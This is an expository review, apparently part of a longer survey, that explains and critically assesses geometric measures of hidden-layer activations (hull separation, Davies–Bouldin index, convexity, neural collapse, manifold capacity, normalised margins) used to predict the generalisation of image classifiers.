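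Jia and colleagues state that checking whether hulls are separate is computationally infeasible. That seems to be a mistake. The volume of an overlap is hard to compute in high dimension, but a linear programme can decide whether there is any overlap. It looks for non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ on the cats $x_i$ and $\beta_j$ on the dogs $z_j$ such that

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i = \sum_j \beta_j z_j, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = \sum_j \beta_j = 1.$$

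The hulls share a point if such weights exist, and are disjoint otherwise. For two CIFAR-10 classes at one of these layers, the programme has 10,000 unknowns and 1,026 equations, which standard software can easily handle.

If a network has 100% training accuracy, the convex hulls of its classes' training activations must be disjoint at the last hidden layer, so there is no need to check. The output scores are linear in that layer's activations, so the difference between the cat and dog scores defines a linear boundary between the two classes. This applies to Jia and colleagues' MNIST network, and approximately to all the networks in the PGDL competition, whose training accuracy is close to 100%. Testing whether the hulls are disjoint at that layer would give nearly the same result for every PGDL network, so it could not rank them.

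The distance between the hulls can still vary, and it is twice the largest possible linear margin. Crisp and Burges note in *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* that the best flat boundary, by the standard of a support vector machine, bisects the shortest line between the two hulls. Let $a$ in the cats' hull and $b$ in the dogs' hull be the closest points, and let the boundary cross the line between them at its midpoint, at right angles. Every cat is then at least $\|a - b\|/2$ from the boundary, because if one were closer, moving from $a$ towards it would reach a point in the cats' hull closer to $b$. The same holds for dogs. No other boundary has a larger margin, because a boundary at least $m$ from every training point keeps the hulls at least $2m$ apart. In the toy table, the closest points are Cat B and Dog A, 2.45 units apart, so the margin is 1.22.

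This is the margin of the best flat boundary in a layer, not of the network's own boundary, which is usually curved when traced back to an earlier layer. Like other measures built on the row cloud, it needs normalising before one compares layers or networks. Jia and colleagues found that distances within a class grew almost exponentially with depth.

A single outlier can also make two hulls overlap. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* deals with this by shrinking the hulls, as do Crisp and Burges. Both cap the weight of any one example in an average, so that no point of the shrunken hull depends too heavily on one example. A cap of 1 leaves the hull unchanged. For a class of $n$ points, a cap of $1/n$ forces all the weights to be equal, which leaves only the class mean. Intermediate caps can separate classes whose full hulls overlap, provided their means differ. In the crossing example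 both means are at (1, 1), so no cap helps.

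## How compact, separable and convex the classes are

The distance between two class means does not show whether the classes overlap. The Davies–Bouldin index takes account of how widely each class spreads as well. Let $S_i$ be the spread of class $i$, which is the typical distance of its activation vectors from their mean, and let $M_{ij}$ be the distance between the means of classes $i$ and $j$. With $\kappa$ classes, the index is

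$$\mathrm{DB} = \frac{1}{\kappa} \sum_{i=1}^{\kappa} \max_{j \neq i} \frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}}.$$

For each class, the formula takes the score for the other class least well separated from it, then averages these scores over all classes. A low value means the classes are compact and far apart.

Suppose classes A, B and C have spreads of 1, 1 and 2. The means of A and B are 4 units apart, those of A and C are 6 apart, and those of B and C are 5 apart. The ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 for A and B, 3/6 = 0.5 for A and C, and 3/5 = 0.6 for B and C. The largest ratio is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for both B and C, so the index is their average, (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.57. If C's spread doubled to 4, the index would rise to about 0.94.

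Multiplying all activations by ten multiplies the spreads and the distances alike, so the index does not change, which makes it easier to compare across networks than a raw distance. A single outlier among thousands of points has little effect on the index but can make two hulls overlap. The index cannot detect separation that does not show up in the means. If one class forms a ring around another, both may have the same mean, and the index is then infinite even though a circle separates the classes perfectly.

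### The winning entry in PGDL

Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe their winning entry in the PGDL competition in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. They multiplied the Davies–Bouldin index by the network's error rate on blended training images. They made each blend by averaging two images of the same class pixel by pixel, and counted an error whenever the network put the blend in a different class. The product should be small for a network that keeps its classes compact and classifies the blends well.

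They chose same-class blends because other alterations, such as changing colours or cropping, suit some datasets and not others. An unsuitable alteration produces images unlike any in the training data, and every network may do no better than chance on them. Blends of images from different classes would have the same drawback, since a network that wasn't trained on such blends is likely to do badly on them however well it generalises. Same-class blends may also expose memorised label errors. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", the network can memorise that label, but it will probably not classify a blend of that photograph and one of a real cat as a cat.

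The team entered this product and two measures based on margins. One is the average margin on blended images, and the other is the average margin on images with altered contrast, zoom or orientation. The table gives their CMI scores on each task.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index × blend error | 0.00 | 32.05 | 31.79 | 15.92 | 43.99 | 12.59 | 9.24 | 25.86 |
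| Margin on blends | 1.11 | 47.33 | 43.22 | 34.57 | 11.46 | 21.98 | 1.48 | 20.78 |
| Margin on altered images | 5.73 | 44.60 | 47.22 | 22.82 | 8.67 | 11.97 | 1.28 | 15.25 |

If all groups of networks were alike, the product's scores on the final tasks would correspond to ordering between 68% (Task 8) and 87% (Task 6) of pairs correctly. It scored 0 on Task 1, so for at least one choice of hyperparameters to hold fixed, it carried no information about which of two VGG-like networks had the larger generalisation gap.

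The team's best average on the leaderboard tasks (4 and 5) was 38.90, and its winning average on the final tasks was 22.92. These scores belong to different measures, so the 41% fall between them isn't by itself evidence of overfitting to the leaderboard. The margin on blends scored 38.90 on the leaderboard tasks and 13.93 on the final tasks, a fall of 64%. The margin on altered images fell by 73%. The product hardly changed, scoring 23.86 on the leaderboard tasks and 22.92 on the final tasks. Its average over all four earlier tasks was lower than both, at 19.94.

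The organisers considered all three of a team's submissions for the prize, as they announced in the forum post *Details of the final phase and change of date*. The product had the lowest leaderboard average of the team's three measures. With only one submission, the team would probably have entered the margin on blends, so the winning score of 22.92 was partly due to the luck of having three attempts.

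It is unclear how much of the product's success came from the activations. Natekar and Sharma report separate scores for its two factors, the blend error and the index, only on Tasks 1 and 2. On Task 2, the blend error alone scored 22.75 and the index alone 7.98, against 32.05 for the product. On Task 1, the blend error scored 0 and the index 1.76. The blend error, which depends on the network's decisions about points in pixel space, seems to have contributed more than the compactness of the classes.

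The choice of layer also made a large difference. The general-purpose version of the index uses the first layer, because the networks in a task may differ in depth and their later layers do not match up. At the third layer from the end, the index alone reached 25.22 on Task 1 and 22.19 on Task 2. Those scores are probably optimistic, since Natekar and Sharma already knew the two tasks when they chose that layer. They had expected middle and later layers to work best, reasoning that early layers detect edges and simple shapes. For the same reason, the success of a first-layer index is hard to take as evidence that the network had formed compact concepts of cats and dogs.

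Natekar and Sharma conclude that compact, clustered activations help a network generalise. Their conditional mutual information (CMI) scores do not establish this, because the score is the same whether compact networks have smaller or larger generalisation gaps. A signed rank correlation would show which they have.

### Convex class regions

A blended image lies halfway along the straight line between two images of its class. If the region of pixel space that the network assigns to the class were convex, every blend of two correctly classified images would fall inside it, and the blend error would be zero. The blend error in the winning entry is therefore a rough test of convexity. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) developed two more thorough tests in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* and applied them layer by layer.

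One motivation for measuring convexity comes from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that natural concepts correspond to convex regions in human mental representations. If two colours are both red, for example, any colour between them should be red too, so a learner can extend a convex concept to new cases by interpolation.

To compute the Euclidean score at a layer, Tětková and colleagues take pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the same class. They feed ten evenly spaced points on the line between each pair's activation vectors through the remaining layers. The score is the share of these points that the network assigns to the same class as the pair. At the last hidden layer the score is always 1, because the class regions there are convex.

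Activations may instead lie on a curved surface, in which case a straight line between two of them passes through empty space. The graph score therefore uses paths that run from one data point to the next.

1. Connect each activation vector to its ten nearest neighbours, with edge lengths equal to the distances between them.
2. Pick two vectors that the network assigns to the same class, and find the shortest path between them along the edges.
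3. Record the share of the intermediate points on the path that belong to the class. Two directly connected vectors score 1, and two vectors with no path between them score 0.
4. Average over many pairs.

If a path between two cats has four intermediate points and one of them is a dog, the path scores 0.75. With random labels and $C$ equally common classes, the average score would be about $1/C$.

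Tětková and colleagues applied both scores to five networks that had learned from unlabelled data. The networks handled photographs, recordings of wrist movements, spoken digits, newsgroup posts and images of blood cells. Both scores were always well above the random baseline, and fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) generally raised them, as one would expect if fine-tuning gathers each class together. These results do not measure how well the networks perform on new data.

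Tětková and colleagues tested prediction by comparing classes. They measured each class's convexity before fine-tuning and its recall (the share of the class's examples that the network recognises) afterwards. The correlation was 0.24 for the Euclidean score and 0.22 for the graph score, each with a margin of error of 0.06. They describe this association as strong, but convexity accounts for about 6% and 5% of the variation in recall, respectively. The correlations also pool classes from all five domains, although Tětková and colleagues warn that the scores are not comparable across domains. And a class that is easy to recognise might have both a convex region and a high recall without the convexity affecting the recall.

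None of this shows whether networks with more convex class regions have smaller generalisation gaps. The closest test is in Natekar and Sharma's PGDL entry. Besides blending images, they blended pairs of same-class activation vectors at the first convolutional layer and counted the errors. This amounts to a Euclidean score with one intermediate point instead of ten and true labels instead of predicted ones. The measure scored 2.24 on Task 1 and 12.11 on Task 2, so on present evidence convexity predicts generalisation weakly, working on some collections of networks and hardly at all on others.

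### Space folding

Lines between inputs also show how a network bends its input space. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose neurons output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. Each input's activations are reduced to a string of bits, with a 1 for each active hidden neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ.

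As one moves along a straight line, the distance from the starting point always grows, but the Hamming distance from the starting string of bits can shrink. Suppose three neurons go through the patterns 000, 100, 110 and 010 along the line. The Hamming distances from the start are 0, 1, 2 and 1. The distance falls at the last step because the first neuron has switched back off. Lewandowski and colleagues call this a fold, and their measure tracks how far such paths turn back.

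A network with one hidden layer cannot produce folds. Each of its neurons switches at a flat boundary in the input space, which a straight line crosses at most once. No neuron can switch back along the line, so the Hamming distance from the start of the line never falls. Neurons in later layers have bent boundaries, which a line can cross twice. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, with a single layer of flat boundaries, a union of regions is convex in the input space exactly when its set of bit patterns is convex under Hamming distance.

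Folding was measured in an artificial network with a deliberately jagged boundary and in networks trained on MNIST. Larger MNIST networks had about the same amount of folding as smaller ones, but folds appeared on a much larger share of the paths between different digits.

A link between folding and generalisation is still a hypothesis, and more folding could plausibly mean better or worse generalisation. Folding lets a network treat distant parts of the input space alike, which helps if they contain the same object, but heavy folding might also reflect a jagged boundary that fits noise. Any test would have to hold depth and size fixed, because folds need at least two hidden layers and become more common in larger networks.

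### Neural collapse

The Davies–Bouldin index runs into a different difficulty at the last hidden layer. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a phenomenon called neural collapse. In the final phase of training, the variation within each class at this layer vanishes, so that all the training images of cats end up at nearly the same point. One measure of collapse appears in Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*:

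$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{P}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $P$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of the activations within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, a form of division for matrices. With a single neuron, this is the variance within classes divided by the variance between their means, and then by the number of classes. It approaches zero as the classes collapse.

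The spreads in the Davies–Bouldin index also approach zero, so any fully collapsed network has an index of 0, whatever its generalisation gap. Natekar and Sharma similarly expected activations just before the output to be consistent in both good and bad networks, and they got their best scores on the public tasks from earlier layers.

Tight training clusters do not guarantee tight test clusters. Suppose two networks each have one neuron in the last hidden layer. Both map every training image of a cat to 0 and every training image of a dog to 10, with the decision boundary at 5. New images follow a bell curve around each of these values, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first network and 4 in the second. The first network then misclassifies 0.6% of new images and the second 10.6%. Their training activations at this layer are identical, so no measure computed from them can distinguish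 the two networks. The index differs on the new images (about 0.4 for the first network and 0.8 for the second), but computing it there requires labelled test data.

Real networks respond differently to training images and new ones. The CIFAR-10 network of Jia and colleagues did, although it performed poorly and the difference may be smaller in other networks. Chou and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Galanti, György and Hutter that neural collapse can carry over to new images, and even to new classes, if a network trains on enough classes with enough examples of each. How well training clusters predict test clusters therefore depends on the amount of data and has to be checked in each setting.

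### The dimension of the activations

Shrinking a class uniformly reduces its spread without changing its shape. A flat disc and a round ball of the same width can have similar spreads, although the disc varies in only two directions and the ball in three. Counting the directions in which a class varies therefore measures an aspect of its shape that spread does not.

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud is the number of coordinates needed to describe a point's position within it. A circle, for instance, has an intrinsic dimension of 1. One can estimate it from the distances between neighbours. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the $d$-dimensional ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre is the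 ratio of the two volumes, so

$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = m^{-d}.$$

On a curve, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand does. Fitting the dimension $d$ to the observed ratios of these two distances gives an estimate that does not depend on the units of the activations.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues studied intrinsic dimension in image classifiers in 2019. According to Chou and colleagues' summary of the result, networks that generalise well often have a low intrinsic dimension in their final layer, and the dimension correlates with test accuracy. This fits the idea that a good classifier discards whatever is irrelevant to the class, such as lighting or position. But the correlation is across networks with different designs, and the design may influence the dimension and the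 accuracy separately.

Chou and colleagues use a simpler count, the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of a class's activations along their principal directions, the ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Four equal variances give a participation ratio of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2. A circle has a ratio of 2 because the measure counts straight directions and doesn't account for curvature.

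### Manifold capacity

Radius and dimension both affect how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes, and the theory of manifold capacity combines them. Gardner and Derrida worked out the capacity of a linear classifier for single points in 1988. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky extended the theory to clouds of points in 2018, and Cohen and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2020. Physicists and neuroscientists in this field call the cloud of one class an object manifold.

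The training classes of a well-fitted network are already separable at the last hidden layer, so capacity measures how much one could discard from the representation before they stopped being separable. Chou and colleagues' version of capacity treats each class as the convex hull of its activation vectors.

1. Divide the classes into two groups, for example one class against another.
2. Project all the hulls onto a randomly chosen subspace with $n$ dimensions.
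3. Check whether a flat boundary still separates the two groups.
4. Find the smallest $n$ for which it does so at least half the time. This is the critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$.

The capacity is $\alpha = P / N_{\text{crit}}$, the number of classes that a linear classifier can separate per dimension. If ten classes can be projected down to as few as 50 dimensions and stay linearly separable, the capacity is 0.2. Capacity averages over many random projections of the activations, whereas a support vector machine measures the best case because it looks for the best boundary in the full space.

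Nobody needs to carry out the projections, because there is a formula:

$$\alpha = \Psi\,\frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}.$$

Here $R$ is the effective radius of the classes relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, $D$ is their effective dimension, and $\Psi$, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes, much as a support vector machine depends only on the points nearest its boundary. With $R = 1$, $D = 10$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, the capacity is 0.18, and ten classes need about 56 dimensions. Halving $D$ reduces this to 28, while halving $R$ instead reduces it to 22.

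Utility, the least intuitive of the three, falls when the network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate. As the classes shrink to points, $R^{-2}$ grows without limit, but the capacity stays finite because even points need some dimensions to be separable. The utility must therefore fall to zero. This is why a collapsed network, whose classes are very tight, has a very low utility.

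### Predicting failure on new classes

Chou and colleagues found that networks with smaller, flatter familiar classes tended to perform worse on unfamiliar ones, even though small, flat classes raise the capacity.

They trained several types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds, giving 48 networks for each combination of architecture and optimiser. All had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise the CIFAR-100 classes, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. The test accuracy of this classifier measures how useful the network's activations are for the new classes.

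Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on the new classes, and CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted these differences only weakly and inconsistently. Effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio all predicted performance on the new classes well across architectures and optimisers, and higher values went with better performance. The same held for a subset of ImageNet, and it made little difference whether Chou and colleagues computed the geometry from training or test images. NC1 was a less reliable predictor. They argue that a network with very flat classes does worse on new ones because it has specialised in a few features that suit its ten original classes and discarded features that other classes would need.

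This is consistent with the finding that low dimension goes with high test accuracy, because the two results concern different tasks. A network that discards everything irrelevant to telling cats from dogs may be excellent at that task but poor at telling maples from oaks. More dimensions are better only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well, since untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalise poorly.

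An earlier paper from the same group, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), examined the new classes' own clouds. Among networks whose features had changed most during training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped, which could not be seen from their accuracy on CIFAR-10. The capacity of the CIFAR-100 classes also dropped, mainly because the clouds' radius grew and their variation became more aligned with their centres. These measurements need labelled examples of the new classes, so they help explain a failure but cannot be used to predict it.

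Chou and colleagues then tested their rule on public networks trained on ImageNet. They used 20 architectures for which PyTorch offers an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. The rule selects the set with the higher effective dimension and utility. It selects neither if the difference in either measure is within the estimation error. The team compared these selections with the accuracy of new linear classifiers on nine datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

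For one RegNet network, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lower the effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2. Accuracy on aircraft falls from 40.4% with the older weights to 23.0% with the newer ones.

Overall, the rule picked the better set of weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy. That contrast is less informative than it looks, because the newer weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy, while the rule picked the older ones for 13 of the 14 architectures in their table of verdicts. Always picking the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons (67%). The rule's lead of seven comparisons comes entirely from one architecture, a wide residual network, for which it picked the newer weights and was right on eight of the nine datasets.

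The comparisons are also not independent, since eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets and each architecture contributes nine comparisons. The rule was right in only 12 of 27 cases for the three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments are therefore better evidence than the public networks. The success does not depend on the theory of capacity in particular, since the other measures that Chou and colleagues tried on the public networks, alone or in pairs, reached between 62% and 76%, and some slightly beat effective dimension and utility.

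The advantage of the older weights also depended on keeping the network frozen. When Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks on flowers and cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracy, although the older ones sometimes learned faster.

The type of shift matters as well. Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted versions of familiar images, with noise, fog or altered brightness. The classes stay the same, so no new classifier is needed. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor here, though not fully reliable, and the link between flattened classes and failure did not hold.

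## Margin distributions measured at several layers

Unlike radius, dimension and capacity, a hidden margin depends on what the later layers do with a layer's activations. It is the shortest distance an activation vector would have to move in its layer's activation space to change the network's prediction. Jiang and colleagues (2018) motivate the idea by dividing a network at the chosen layer into earlier layers, which turn images into features, and later layers, which classify those features. A support vector machine tends to generalise better when its decision boundary lies far from the training points, and the same may hold for the later layers' decision boundary in feature space.

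Mouton warns that papers use the word "margin" for three different quantities. The output margin is the difference between two class scores and takes a single run of the network to compute. The input and hidden margins are distances to a decision boundary and are much harder to compute.

### Why the exact distance is intractable

Let $f_i(x)$ be the score of class $i$ when the layer's activation vector is $x$. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ consists of the points where their scores tie, so the distance from $x$ to it is

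$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta).$$

If both scores are linear in $x$, the boundary is flat and a simple formula gives the distance. In a deep network the boundary usually bends, and its nearest point may lie in any direction. Many image classifiers use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the scores are linear, and finding the nearest point where they tie is an easy quadratic programme. But $k$ neurons have up to $2^k$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred neurons, and the region of inputs that produces any one of them may contain a piece of the boundary.

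*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) considers the closely related problem of deciding whether any input that satisfies certain linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. Checking whether two classes tie anywhere in a small box around $x$ is one such problem. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) gives an efficient exact method for two-layer networks with polynomial activations, but the classifiers in DEMOGEN and PGDL are not of that type.

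### The first-order estimate

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, avoid the problem by replacing each score with its tangent at $x$:

$$f_i(x+\delta) \approx f_i(x) + \nabla f_i(x) \cdot \delta.$$

Write $g = f_i - f_j$ for the difference between the two scores. The tangents tie where $g(x) + \nabla g(x)\cdot\delta = 0$. A step $\delta$ can change the difference by at most $\|\nabla g(x)\|\,\|\delta\|$, so it must have a length of at least $|g(x)|/\|\nabla g(x)\|$ to produce a tie. A step of exactly that length, taken straight down the gradient if $g(x)$ is positive, does produce one. The estimated distance is therefore

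$$\hat d(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|}.$$

Jiang and colleagues take $i$ to be the true class and $j$ the highest-scoring other class, so the estimate is positive for a correctly classified image and negative for a misclassified one. Class $j$ may not have the nearest boundary, so this choice adds a further approximation.

For a linear classifier the formula is exact, and it agrees with the margin of a support vector machine. For a curved score it can be too small or too large. Suppose a layer has one neuron and $g(x) = x^2 - 1$. From $x = 2$, the boundary at 1 is one unit away, but the estimate is 3/4. If instead $g(x) = \tanh x$, which levels off, the boundary at 0 is two units away, but the estimate is 13.6. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) object in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* that the approximation takes a lot of computation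 and has no guarantee of accuracy. Accuracy matters less here than it would for certifying that no small change to an image can change the network's prediction, because a complexity measure only has to vary with the generalisation gap.

### Rescaling the layers

Raw margins at a hidden layer can change even when the network's outputs do not, and a better approximation of the margins would not fix this. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and biases of one layer by 10 makes that layer's activations ten times as large. Dividing the next layer's weights by 10 cancels the change, so the network gives every image the same scores as before. But all distances in the rescaled layer's activation space, including the margins, are now ten times as long.

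Jiang and colleagues correct for this with the layer's total variance (they call it the total variation). One computes the variance of each neuron's activation over the training set and adds these variances up:

$$\nu = \sum_m \operatorname{Var}(x_m), \qquad \text{normalised margin} = \frac{\hat d(x)}{\sqrt{\nu}}.$$

The square root of $\nu$ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the activation vectors from their mean, so it grows in proportion to the activations. In the toy table of cats and dogs, the variances are 1.25, 5 and 0.25, so the typical distance is about 2.55. The best flat boundary's margin is 1.22, about half the typical distance, and normalisation reduces it to 0.48.

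Suppose an image in a deeper network has a score difference of 3, a gradient norm of 6 and a total variance of 4. The raw margin is 3/6 = 0.5, and dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 0.25. Multiplying the activations by 10 and rescaling the next layer to compensate leaves the score difference at 3, reduces the gradient norm to 0.6 and raises the total variance to 400. The raw margin rises to 3/0.6 = 5, but dividing by $\sqrt{400} = 20$ still gives 0.25.

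Normalisation corrects for rescaling only if all of a layer's neurons change by the same factor. In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a single neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a layer with a normalised margin of 0.25 has two neurons that contribute equally to the variance and to the squared gradient norm. Rescaling one of them in this way reduces the normalised margin to about 0.05. Batch normalisation may keep real networks from becoming so unbalanced, but the normalised margin does not depend only on the function the network computes.

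### From margins to a predicted gap

Among three CIFAR-10 networks with test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%, the more accurate networks tend to have larger normalised margins. At the input layer, however, margins are slightly smaller in the best network than in the worst. Jiang and colleagues therefore combine margins from several layers.

1. Pick four evenly spaced layers, counting the input as one of them.
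2. At each layer, compute the normalised margin of every correctly classified training image.
3. Summarise each layer's margins by five statistics: the median, the first and third quartiles, and a lower and an upper fence.
4. Take the logarithm of all 20 statistics, which together form the network's margin signature.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the generalisation gap from the signature.

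The fences mark the ends of the distribution, excluding outliers. The upper fence is the largest margin no more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile, and the lower fence is the smallest margin no more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first. If the first and third quartiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the interquartile range is 0.2, so the upper fence is the largest margin up to 0.7. The lower cutoff is −0.1, and since all the margins are positive, the lower fence is the smallest margin.

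With $\theta_k$ for the statistics, the predicted gap is

$$\hat g = b + \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k \log \theta_k.$$

Doubling a statistic shifts the prediction by a fixed number of points, whatever the statistic's starting value. The signature always uses four layers, so it has the same length for a nine-layer network as for a 32-layer one.

Jiang and colleagues drop misclassified images mainly because their margins are negative and so have no logarithm. They also cite a 1998 suggestion by Bartlett that bounds on a classifier's error may be tighter if they are based only on correctly classified examples, provided these make up a large share of the training set. DEMOGEN's most heavily regularised networks hardly meet that condition, and the discarded images are the hardest for them to classify.

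An appendix to the study reports results for signatures that include the misclassified images and omit the logarithms. Among signatures without logarithms, including these images changes the held-out $R^2$ for the gap by 0.05 or less in every group. For the residual networks on CIFAR-10, signatures that include the misclassified images predict test accuracy much better than they predict the gap, with a held-out $R^2$ of 0.96 against 0.61. This is probably because training accuracy can largely be inferred from the negative margins. In that group, Unterthiner and colleagues found a Kendall's $\tau$ between training and test accuracy of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the networks' width, so training accuracy alone would rank most pairs of networks correctly.

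### Results on DEMOGEN

The table gives two scores for each predictor. The first is the adjusted $R^2$, which Jiang and colleagues computed on the same networks they used for fitting, with a penalty for the number of statistics. The second is the held-out $R^2$, averaged over the ten splits.

| Predictor | 216 convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 residual, CIFAR-10 | 324 residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
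| Full signature | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Without normalisation | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Without logarithms | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Moments instead of quartiles | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Best single statistic, four layers | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
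| Best four numbers | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Output margins | 0.73 / 0.70 | – | – |

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*, a post on Google's research blog (Jiang, 2019), describes the relationship between the gap and the log-transformed statistics as "almost perfectly linear". This description is based on a plot of true gaps against predicted ones. Any regression that fits well gives points near a straight line in such a plot, so the line isn't evidence of a simple law linking margins to the gap.

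The 2018 paper lists errors of 1.5, 0.40 and 1.6 for the three groups and labels them mean squared errors in thousandths. If that label were correct, the second figure would require the gaps to be more spread out than their range of 6 to 13.5 points allows. The figures do fit the $R^2$ values if they are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, in which case the typical held-out errors are about 2.0, 0.5 and 1.9 points. The residual networks on CIFAR-10 have the lowest $R^2$ but also the smallest errors, because their gaps hardly differ. For a network near 90% accuracy, estimating accuracy from about 3,600 labelled test images would also give an error of 0.5 points. But always guessing the group's average gap would already be as accurate as an estimate from more than 600 images.

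### Which ingredients matter

Measuring margins at several layers made much difference in only one group of networks. Using four layers instead of the best single layer raised the held-out $R^2$ from 0.33 to 0.81 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.94 to 0.96 for those on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues state that a single layer is not enough, which seems too strong for the CIFAR-100 networks. The held-out scores show that the best single layer varies, which is a better argument for using several.

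| Layer | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| First hidden layer measured | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Second | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Third | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Someone who always measured the third of these hidden layers would do best in two groups and worst in the last.

Describing the whole distribution also improves prediction. Using one statistic at each of four layers instead lowers the held-out score by about 0.2 in the convolutional group and on CIFAR-100, and by 0.4 in the remaining group. The exact choice of summary matters much less, since the alternative signature, which uses the first five moments (averages of the margins' powers), lowers the score by only 0.03 to 0.07.

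Logarithms add between 0.06 and 0.15, and normalisation between 0.02 and 0.07. Normalisation may add so little because a regression on logged margins can already partly correct for a layer's scale. In log form, normalising subtracts half the logarithm of the total variance from each of a layer's five statistics. If their coefficients add up to zero, this amount cancels out, so the regression can remove the layer's scale without normalisation, which a linear combination of unlogged margins cannot do. The closest test is a baseline that used the values of Elsayed and colleagues' margin loss at the same four layers, without logarithms or normalisation. Its held-out $R^2$ was negative in all three groups, though it also had only one number per layer rather than five.

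The output-margin baseline comes from a 2017 generalisation bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. It divides each output margin by a measure of the network's complexity based on the size of its weights. With the same five statistics, the baseline has an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.73 and the best hidden layer has 0.86, so the advantage of hidden margins does not come only from using 20 statistics instead of five. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the bound, which is meant to give a guaranteed upper limit, not an accurate estimate. They left it out for the residual networks because skip connections make it unclear how to apply the bound.

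*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* later predicted generalisation better than the margin signatures did on all three groups, using each network's accuracy on artificial images. This accuracy had an $R^2$ between 0.928 and 0.995 when used directly as the prediction, without a regression fitted to other networks.

### Fitted coefficients

The full signature's scores come from three separate regressions, one for each group, each with 20 coefficients and a constant. The coefficients differ greatly between groups: for the third quartile at the first hidden layer measured, they are 0.96 for the convolutional group, 1.44 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10 and −14.3 for those on CIFAR-100. A positive coefficient means that a larger margin goes with a larger predicted gap when the other 19 statistics are held fixed. The coefficients do not show how margins relate to generalisation, because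 neighbouring quartiles tend to rise and fall together. A regression can therefore give one quartile a large positive coefficient and the next a large negative one with little effect on its predictions.

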